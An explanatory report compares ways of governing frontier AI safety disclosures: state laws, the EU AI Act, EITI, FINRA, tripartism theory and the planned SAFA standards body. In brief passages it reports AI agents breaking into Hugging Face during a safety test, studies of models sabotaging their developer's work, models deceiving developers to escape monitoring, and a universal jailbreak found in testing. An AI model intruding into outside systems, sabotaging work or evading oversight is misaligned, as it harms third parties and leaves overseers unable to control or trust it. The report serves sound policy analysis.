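# Multi-stakeholder bodies with civil-society seats for governing frontier AI safety disclosures

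## What is disclosed about frontier AI safety, and who sits on the bodies that oversee it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and they know far more about the results than outsiders do. A safety disclosure is information that a developer gives the public, a regulator or a trusted body about its models' dangers, tests, safeguards and incidents. Until 2025, developers decided almost entirely for themselves what to disclose. The European Union and California have since set a legal minimum, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

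A legal minimum leaves open which tests count, how much detail a reader needs, and who checks the answers. One proposal is to give these questions to a multi-stakeholder body, whose governing board includes at least companies and civil society (non-commercial, non-governmental organisations), and often governments. Such bodies already oversee disclosure in mining and assess how internet companies handle privacy and free expression. Others prefer an expert body run by or with the industry, or would leave the questions to legislators and regulators.

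### What developers disclose

The basic document is the safety framework, in which a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and what it will do when a model develops them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. Frameworks became common after sixteen companies voluntarily pledged in May 2024 to publish them. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the pledges in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

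A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards for it. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it was treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In a risk report, the developer argues how much danger remains overall. Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025 on the chance that its models might sabotage its work.

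During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code and models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 counts the break-in among the reasons for the industry's sudden interest in common standards.

The last kind of disclosure is audit findings, an outsider's conclusions on whether the developer did what it had promised. No US state law yet in force requires them. The nearest example is probably the review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that review covered one report and was much narrower than an audit of a company.

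Developers can also report through a common template, the voluntary framework that the G7's Hiroshima process opened in February 2025. Its questions cover risk identification, testing, mitigation and incident handling. Twenty organisations in seven countries had reported by the time of *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website in favour of extending the scheme. The template makes answers easier to compare but does not by itself ensure that they are true.

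### Who gets to see it

A developer can disclose the same fact to the public, a regulator, or a confidential reviewer. The public gets frameworks and system cards, usually with some passages removed. A regulator gets incident reports and other material that the public never sees. A confidential reviewer, such as an auditor, may read the full documents on the developer's premises and publish only conclusions.

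The companies at Seoul accepted this division in principle. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and said they should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks, which a company could do by stating that civil society takes no part.

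Civil-society members of an oversight body who see only public documents can judge whether a disclosure is clear and covers the right subjects, but they have little way of telling whether it is accurate. Members who see confidential material will probably have to accept secrecy terms, which would stop them from telling the organisations that sent them what they have read.

### What the law already requires

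The three American state laws share most of their wording. All three apply to "frontier models", trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and put the heavier duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

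California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

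New York and Illinois copied nearly all of this. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
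| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the Californian date, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois starting date. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

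A smaller difference in wording may come to matter. California and Illinois ask a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's new office may also consider adding reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it alone could end up writing much of the detail that advocates of a multi-stakeholder body want their own board to write.

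Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within thirty days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may well be the only outsider who sees the unredacted documents.

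All three states define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does this outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face hurt nobody, the developer would probably have no duty to report it unless it fit this last category.

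The public will see little of these reports. All three states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests and plan to publish yearly summaries without names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The EU directs disclosures more towards the regulator. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they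 publish summaries only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk.

The current American rules may not last. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require publication, risk plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations. The office of one of its sponsors said the Act is part of a package that would replace the three state laws with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form federal action on AI would take.

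None of these laws sets a particular test or pass mark. A developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. But the first subject an American framework must address is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Any standards body could therefore influence legally required disclosures without having legal power, if developers treated its work as best practice.

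### Seats, votes and vetoes

Bodies described as "multi-stakeholder" give their participants very different amounts of power. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017), a survey of 45 such initiatives that set international standards, found no agreed definition of the term. The definition used here requires civil society to sit on the governing board, because a body can easily have civil-society members with no say in its decisions.

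A constituency is a group that holds seats as a bloc, such as companies, governments or civil society. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no constituency sustains an objection, so each has a veto. Suppose these three constituencies each hold a third of the seats, and the companies oppose publishing failed safety tests. The other two could outvote them under majority voting, but under consensus the companies can block the proposal. Civil society can likewise block a standard it thinks is too weak, and the old rules stay in place until the constituencies agree.

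Members with voting seats share in the decision. Members with advisory seats are heard regularly and sometimes see drafts early, but the people who decide can ignore their advice. Consultation involves no seat; the body asks for comments and can use or ignore them. California's act includes a consultation provision. The state's technology department must take account of "input from stakeholders" when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model. The act names academics, industry, the open-source community and governmental entities as examples of stakeholders, but does not name civil-society organisations.

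Who fills the seat also matters. An NGO representative answers to an organisation that has a position to defend and may have staff who can read a technical report, while a citizen chosen by lot takes part as a member of the general public and answers to nobody. Either may be a lay participant (someone without technical training in AI), though an NGO that has an engineer can send one.

On paper, the older bodies do fairly well at seating civil society. Of the 44 initiatives that disclosed who sat on their boards, 43 had both industry and civil society members, and 19 had government members. Industry and civil society had equal numbers on only seven of those 43 boards, and civil society was the largest group on 18. Only six of the 44 boards had seats for communities affected by the companies' operations. One in five initiatives could not sanction members. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights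 Center collected these figures from the initiatives' own websites and did not test whether the rules worked in practice, so the figures show only how the initiatives were designed a decade ago. The underrepresentation of affected communities is harder to fix in AI than in mining. People who live beside a mine can choose a delegate, but a frontier model might harm almost anyone, which is one reason to choose citizens by lot.

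### The bodies compared

The most useful comparison is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), in which governments, companies and civil society jointly oversee disclosure of oil, gas and mining revenues. It began in the early 2000s, and more than fifty countries now take part. In each country, a national group with members from all three constituencies oversees the publication of what companies pay and what the government receives. An international board maintains the common standard and assesses each country against it.

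EITI's division of seats could carry over to AI quite easily, but two of its other features do not. Its members are governments, which can order the companies on their territory to report. Also, both the company and the government have records of a mining payment, which can be compared, whereas usually only the developer has a record of an internal test result.

The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, brings together internet and telecoms companies, NGOs, academics and investors to address government demands for censorship and user data. Its board reviews outside assessments of the member companies. Large technology companies started Partnership on AI in 2016. Its board includes representatives from companies and non-profits, and it publishes guidance on responsible AI, including for developers of large models.

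Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its founding plan gave the companies a working group and an executive board, and provided for an advisory board to offer outside perspectives and for consultation with civil society. The EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, which first met in June 2026, advises the Commission and the board of member states. At its second meeting, in November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected one co-chair for its commercial members and one for its non-commercial members (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). The non-commercial co-chair works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights organisation.

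The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is so far only a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name and most of the detail come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds and largely runs it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members. SAFA's planned work includes rules for reporting incidents and a system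 for accrediting auditors, but its backers had not settled who could join, according to 李.

| Body | Who sits | How it decides | Can it compel disclosure? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITI | Governments, companies and civil society, all with votes | Seeks consensus; can vote if that fails | Through member governments, which agree to publish and to make companies report | Can suspend or remove a country |
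| Global Network Initiative | Companies, civil society, academics and investors, all with votes | By its board, which seeks agreement across constituencies | Only from member companies, which accept outside assessment | Can end a company's membership |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and non-profits, with votes | By its board | No | No penalty for ignoring its guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies; outsiders advise | By a company-led board | No such power in its founding plan | No such power in its founding plan |
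| EU AI Act Advisory Forum | Commercial and non-commercial members, all advisory | By its own rules of procedure; the result is advice | No; the AI Office can | No; the Commission can |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

As of December 2026, none of these six bodies has both voting civil-society seats and power over frontier safety disclosures. EITI and the Global Network Initiative have voting civil-society seats and some means of enforcement, but their standards cover other subjects. Partnership on AI has such seats and works on frontier AI safety, but developers can ignore it without consequence. A less well-known body might have both the seats and the power, though the state laws do not create one. Public officials hold the existing power over disclosures. The broadest such power, New York's authority to add to what developers must report, belongs to an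 office in which the act reserves no seat for civil society.

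## The case for giving civil society an equal share of control

Supporters of an equal share argue that regulators tend to grow too close to the companies they oversee, and that an outsider with legal powers can stop this from harming the public. Ayres and Braithwaite give the fullest theoretical version of this argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They call the arrangement tripartism, after its three parties, and first set it out in an article, *Tripartism* (1991).

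The third player is a public-interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental organisation in pollution control. The group and all its members can see whatever information the regulator has. The group also has a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company. These powers match the regulator's, but they fall short of the veto that each constituency holds under a consensus rule.

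### The game between regulator and company

The argument builds on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a game that a regulator and a firm play repeatedly. In his example, a factory can look for an efficient way to cut its sulphur emissions or evade the rules. The regulator can overlook technical violations or enforce the rules to the letter. If both cooperate, the factory spends $2 million and cuts emissions by 100 tons. If neither does, it spends $3 million and cuts them by only 75 tons.

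Each side can also exploit the other. If the factory evades a trusting regulator, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the regulator lets the factory invest in its own method and then also demands the legally required equipment, the factory spends $4 million and removes 125 tons.

A frontier AI developer and an office that receives its safety disclosures could face the same choices. The points in this table are illustrative, and each cell lists the developer's points first.

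| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every word |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses openly | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer hides bad results | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the developer and the regulator play only once, the developer hides results and the regulator is strict. The developer does better by hiding results whether the regulator is flexible (5 points instead of 4) or strict (3 instead of 0). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the developer does. They end up with 3 points each, when they could have had 4 each if the developer had shared results and the regulator had been flexible.

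This changes when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each side begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A developer that starts hiding results gains one point in that round but loses one in every later round, because the regulator is now strict and the developer gets 3 points instead of 4. The developer therefore does better by cooperating if it cares enough about the future and expects to keep dealing with the same regulator. With these numbers, it must value each round more than half as much as the one before it.

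The conditions that help cooperation also help capture, in which the regulator comes to care about the company's interests as well as the public's. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute, when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and many of the people qualified to inspect them have probably worked for one. The usual remedy is to rotate staff, but that breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

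Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a number, α, between 0 and 1. A captured regulator values each outcome at (1 − α) times its own points plus α times the company's points. If the developer in the table hides results and the regulator lets it, the regulator scores 0 and the developer scores 5, so the regulator values the outcome at 5α. Retaliating would give them 3 points each, which the regulator values at 3. Once α is above 0.6, the regulator prefers to do nothing, and the developer can hide results in every round.

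Moderate capture is useful, however. A regulator that gives no weight to the developer's interests is tempted to be strict even with an open developer, because strictness earns it 5 points and cooperation earns 4. Capture reduces the 5 points to 5(1 − α), which is less than 4 when α is above 0.2. When α is between 0.2 and 0.6, the regulator is reasonable with an open developer but still punishes one that hides results. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to keep it while preventing the harmful kind.

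### What a third player changes

Suppose α has reached 0.7, and the regulator ignores a developer that hides bad test results. A public-interest group that the developer has not captured sees the same information as the regulator and takes the developer to court. If the group wins, the developer gets 3 points instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it would have got by disclosing openly.

The developer could try to win over the group as well, but it would have to give up more points. Suppose capturing either the regulator or the group takes 0.6 points a round. Hiding results is worth one extra point, so capturing the regulator alone is profitable. Capturing both takes 1.2 points, more than the developer gains. Each additional group with the same rights raises that total, because any one of them can sue.

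Civil-society groups get most of their bargaining power from the right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to use it rarely, since going to court is expensive and negotiation gives them more influence. But they think a company has little reason to listen to a group in a meeting if the group can do nothing afterwards.

Ayres and Braithwaite also make a democratic argument that does not depend on their game-theoretic model. A law that protects the public usually brings a small benefit to each of many people and a large cost to a few companies. Voters may get such a law passed, but only the companies stay to argue about how officials apply it. If the regulator wants what the law requires and the company wants less, they will probably settle on less. A group that asks for more than the law requires pulls the result back towards the law. They add that people who bear a risk should take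 part in decisions about it even if the decisions do not improve. This seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where the people at risk are very hard to organise.

A third player may also know things that the other two do not. In the nursing homes Braithwaite studied, an inspector might come once a year, but the residents eat the food every day, so they are the best people to check whether the home keeps a promise to serve meals hot. Civil-society organisations could have a similar advantage in spotting harms that appear once a model is in use, but not in checking a company's internal tests.

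Other parts of the theory also apply only partly to AI. Access to a regulator's information is only as useful as the information the regulator has, and even Illinois officials will see only redacted audit reports. A private body such as the planned SAFA could give civil society groups a seat, but only a legislature could give those groups the right to sue under a statute. Most importantly, Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to enforce rules that a legislature or regulator has already settled, whereas much of the dispute in frontier AI is about what the rules should be. They thought tripartism might be worth extending to writing rules, but said that a single group would then be too narrow a basis for participation.

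Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and do not estimate its cost, which could be large. The Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace health and safety representatives and only 200 government inspectors, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted research on whether that was good value.

### Captured groups and zealous groups

An obvious objection is that the company could capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer with an idea from economics, the contestable market, in which even a monopolist keeps its prices down for fear of attracting a competitor. If members can see what their representative has agreed to, they can vote the representative out, and a rival group can compete for the seat. They also think some activists are incorruptible, and give the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader as an example.

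This does not require many people to pay attention. One of the two had run the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which sent representatives to about fifty standards committees at a time. Few of the federation's members read the representatives' reports, but enough did to remove a representative occasionally. When the federation turned down a seat, it sometimes asked for the drafts and minutes anyway, which let the committee's members know that it might join later.

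This answer is weaker for AI, because contestability depends on ordinary members seeing the information. A developer cannot safely send detailed results about biological weapons to everyone in a large organisation. If only the representative sees them, the members may never find out that their representative has become too friendly with the company. There may also be few rival groups that can understand a technical report. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state pay for technical and legal help, and they accept that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information.

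They worry more about the opposite problem, a group so zealous that it attacks cooperative companies. In the table, a group with the regulator's original preferences would also get 5 points for being strict with an open developer. They respond that exclusion encourages zealotry. A group without information cannot tell an open developer from one that hides results, so it cannot reward openness. It also expects to be shut out next time, so it takes whatever it can get now. If it cannot win practical improvements, it has only symbolic victories to show its members. A group with a seat and full information can play tit-for-tat like the regulator. If it still prefers to fight, it has to persuade a judge, possibly against the evidence of both the regulator and the company.

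There is little evidence for this. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the powerful union confederations of Australia and Sweden, which generally preferred cooperation to short-term victories. But Scholz found, across 34 American states, that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that bad enforcement may have caused more complaints, rather than the reverse, and that Scholz measured involvement by counting complaints, which give workers no part in decisions. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not show that fuller participation works.

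A 1988 study by Joseph Rees comes closer. He looked at American workplaces where committees of workers and managers took on much of the safety oversight, and found that they quickly agreed on most problems. When they disagreed, managers would accept only what the written regulations required, and some workers deferred to the managers. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that weak and disorganised groups are a bigger danger than zealous ones. The committees could also rely on existing regulations or ask the regulator to interpret them. A body trying to agree on which AI tests a developer must disclose would have much less existing regulation to rely on.

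### What EITI's managers learned

EITI provides practical experience of shared control. Moberg and Rich, who helped manage it, draw lessons from that experience in *Beyond governments*. They begin with BP, which, acting alone, promised in February 2001 to publish its payments to the Angolan government and received a cold letter from the head of the state oil company. BP's chief executive concluded that disclosure by one company or one country at a time was unworkable. An AI developer is less likely to face threats from a host government, but it may reasonably fear that publishing its failed tests will help rivals who keep theirs private.

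Moberg and Rich's main advice is to begin with something narrow, as EITI did with payments and revenues. They admit that payments and revenues may not have been the most important problem in many countries, but governments, companies and campaigners could all agree to work on it. National groups could then move on to whether the deals were good or how the government spent the money. Liberia, for instance, added forestry to its reports, and Mongolia added environmental costs. A body for frontier AI might similarly start with a common format for incident reports and consider later which risks are acceptable.

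They also recommend patience. EITI's members agreed on principles in 2003, on minimum criteria in 2005, and later on indicators for assessing countries. In an earlier note, Rich, then deputy head of the EITI secretariat, defended taking almost five years to reach those indicators. He argued that rules written before anyone had tried the process would have needed constant amendment, although waiting too long makes people cynical. More than eighteen months after the indicators appeared, no country had qualified as compliant.

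The same note stresses the business case. According to Rich, companies resisted EITI out of inertia until institutional investors pressed them to take part. Investors could probably put similar pressure on AI developers if they decided that undisclosed dangers threatened their investments.

Giving civil society seats did not by itself produce good disclosures. By the end of 2008, EITI had fewer than a dozen country reports, most of them of poor quality. Its national groups had brought hostile parties together and reduced tensions, especially after wars, but had little data to discuss. EITI's managers then shifted their effort towards producing better data and getting people to use it. This suggests that AI developers' duty to disclose should take effect without waiting for a board to finish negotiating about it.

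Moberg and Rich acknowledge that shared control can make even simple decisions extremely slow, although participants stick to a decision once they have made it. They also acknowledge that shared governance cannot create political will where a government has none, and that a badly designed body may never agree on more than the minimum every participant will accept. They cite an outside evaluation that found little effect on society in the participating countries.

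They also doubt that the model would suit many other subjects. They think slow but assured progress is worth the effort in few areas of development, and that mining and oil were an exception because all the parties happened to have strong reasons to negotiate at the same time. The parties in frontier AI may now have similar reasons to negotiate, since developers want common standards and the public is worried. The slowness is harder to accept. Three American states had passed disclosure laws less than three years after the Seoul pledges, and a body that took five years to write its indicators could be assessing developers on dangers that had long since changed.

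### What advocates asked for in 2026

Among the 2026 calls for wider participation in AI governance, the Global Network Initiative's came closest to asking for a share of control. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, describes a "participation paradox" in which governments invite civil society to speak at AI summits but exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. At the summit in New Delhi that year, organisers included civil-society sessions in the official programme but kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives.

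Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together, and want someone to track whether participants keep their promises. They are especially concerned about people outside rich countries, who face additional barriers to taking part. Their criticism of the summits is convincing, but the summits produce voluntary declarations, so a full share in writing them would still not let civil society make a developer disclose anything.

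The problem extends beyond summits. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's website, describes a review of 80 projects meant to involve the public or affected groups in AI. The vast majority consulted particular communities about narrow details and gave them no real power to decide.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), the chief executive of Partnership on AI, asked for a shared scientific basis for AI policy. She compared current policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. She wanted governments to build on the UN's scientific panel of 40 researchers, strengthen the institutes that evaluate models, and support open research. Better science would help civil society challenge developers' claims without giving it a vote.

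In September, Finlay (2026) added a proposal for a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil-society groups could attend international discussions. She made it in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, an article written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. The two also wanted independent tests before a model's release, published safety protocols and incident reporting. A regulator could require all of these without any civil-society members on its board.

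In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) chiefly demanded public accountability. She argued that a few executives and officials were making decisions that nobody had elected them to make, and that any governance system must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She objected to the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House that September, and to SAFA's lack of a public supervisor. She cited polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

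Those figures show strong support for independent rules, but they do not show that people want NGOs to help write them. A regulator answerable to an elected legislature might satisfy most respondents. Civil-society board members are also unelected, so Austin's objection to executives making these decisions could apply to them too.

*Tripartism* discusses two ways to deal with this. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would seat and on what conditions, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to pass to a favourite organisation, then seat the groups that collected the most. Either method would make the seats more representative within one country, but people elsewhere would still have no say.

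## The case for an expert standards body run by or with the industry

A board of technical experts would represent the public less directly than a board with civil-society seats, but its supporters think it would judge developers' safety claims better. The best-known plan for such a body is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It calls on the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. The body would be either a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA or a partnership between government and industry, with federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for a great deal of computing.

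Hassabis wrote only that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, adds that independent members would hold a majority. These members would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other recognised experts. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Neither account mentions a civil-society seat. One of the experts might work for an NGO but would not represent it on the board.

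Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers anywhere in the world would need their frontier models to pass before deploying them in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

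The voluntary stage would add little to what already exists. An executive order of 2 June set up a federal review that companies can choose to enter up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The compulsory stage would be a much bigger change and would probably need an act of Congress. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that, by its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

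The plan also focuses more on testing than disclosure. Hassabis would encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, but he does not say how much the body would publish of its findings, or whether the public would learn that a model had failed.

### Why leave it to experts

The first reason is technical skill. Few people can design a good test for deception in a model, and most of them can earn far more at a developer than in government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, has enough expertise or money. These insiders have an interest in a body of their own, but an industry-funded body could pay more than a government agency.

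Public bodies, however, can do this work if they have the resources. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a "universal jailbreak" (a general method of getting round a model's safeguards) and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). This is good evidence for expert testing but not for industry control, because the institute belongs to the British government.

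An expert body could also work quickly. Hassabis wants it to update its tests perhaps every three months and replace any that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. A body as slow as EITI could not keep to that schedule. But choosing tests is different from deciding how much risk the public should bear, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to make that decision.

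Secrecy matters for two reasons. A detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make one. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also train its model to pass them without making the model safer. Hassabis therefore wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them from the developers. A small, vetted staff could keep such secrets more easily than a large coalition. The need for secrecy is a good reason to restrict who reads the results, but a weaker reason to keep civil society off the board, since board members don't need to read the pathogen report to vote on what developers must publish.

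Finally, developers may share more with a body they helped to design. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide overnight. According to Axios, it then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. A developer that fears a repeat has good reason to prefer a known test and to show the tester its results early. The South African outlet TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted outside testing, but by a federal agency with the power to block a release. TechCentral noted that the plan would leave the government's export-control powers intact, so a developer could pass every test and still have its model shut down.

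### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation, but it depends heavily on public law. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises its work.

FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the largest cannot take them all. The board appoints the public governors, who must have no significant business ties to the industry. The law requires at least one governor to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. Public governors are therefore independent individuals, often with backgrounds in finance, regulation or academia, and no NGO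 has a right to choose one.

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which usually publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. Anyone can comment, so civil-society groups can formally object even though they have no vote.

If a brokerage firm misleads its customers, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Expulsion usually ends the business, because the firm can no longer legally deal with the public. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

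In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold such power without government supervision. A body that could keep a frontier model off the American market would have comparable power and would presumably need similar supervision.

FINRA has more than three thousand member firms, so it can punish one without losing much of its income or expertise, whereas a frontier AI body might depend on three or four companies for both.

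### From a supervised body to SAFA

The industry's first choice was a body with federal oversight. Gadinis writes that the Treasury favoured a "FINRA for AI" reporting to one of its officials. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan writes that the draft stalled because it had too little support inside the administration, and both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

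SAFA is the result. OpenAI said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal when it confirmed the joint work. The account of the stalled order comes from The Information's unnamed sources, as does most of what is known about SAFA.

According to these sources, SAFA would also support outside testing before release and define what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice. This makes SAFA more relevant to safety disclosures than Hassabis's original plan. If a developer has promised to "evaluate" a model for biological risk, for example, SAFA could specify which tests count. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, and no one had set out its enforcement powers.

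People discussed for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who had directed President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that some people on the list had not been contacted. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. They are among the most qualified people in the field, but their other roles show how hard it would be to find independent experts, since METR might want accreditation from SAFA and OpenAI would have to follow SAFA's standards.

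Neither 李 nor ETV Bharat reports who would pay for SAFA or mentions civil-society seats. The membership rules were still undecided in September 2026, so the companies could add such seats.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Voluntary review, then a compulsory test | Undecided |
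| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Undecided |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None planned |
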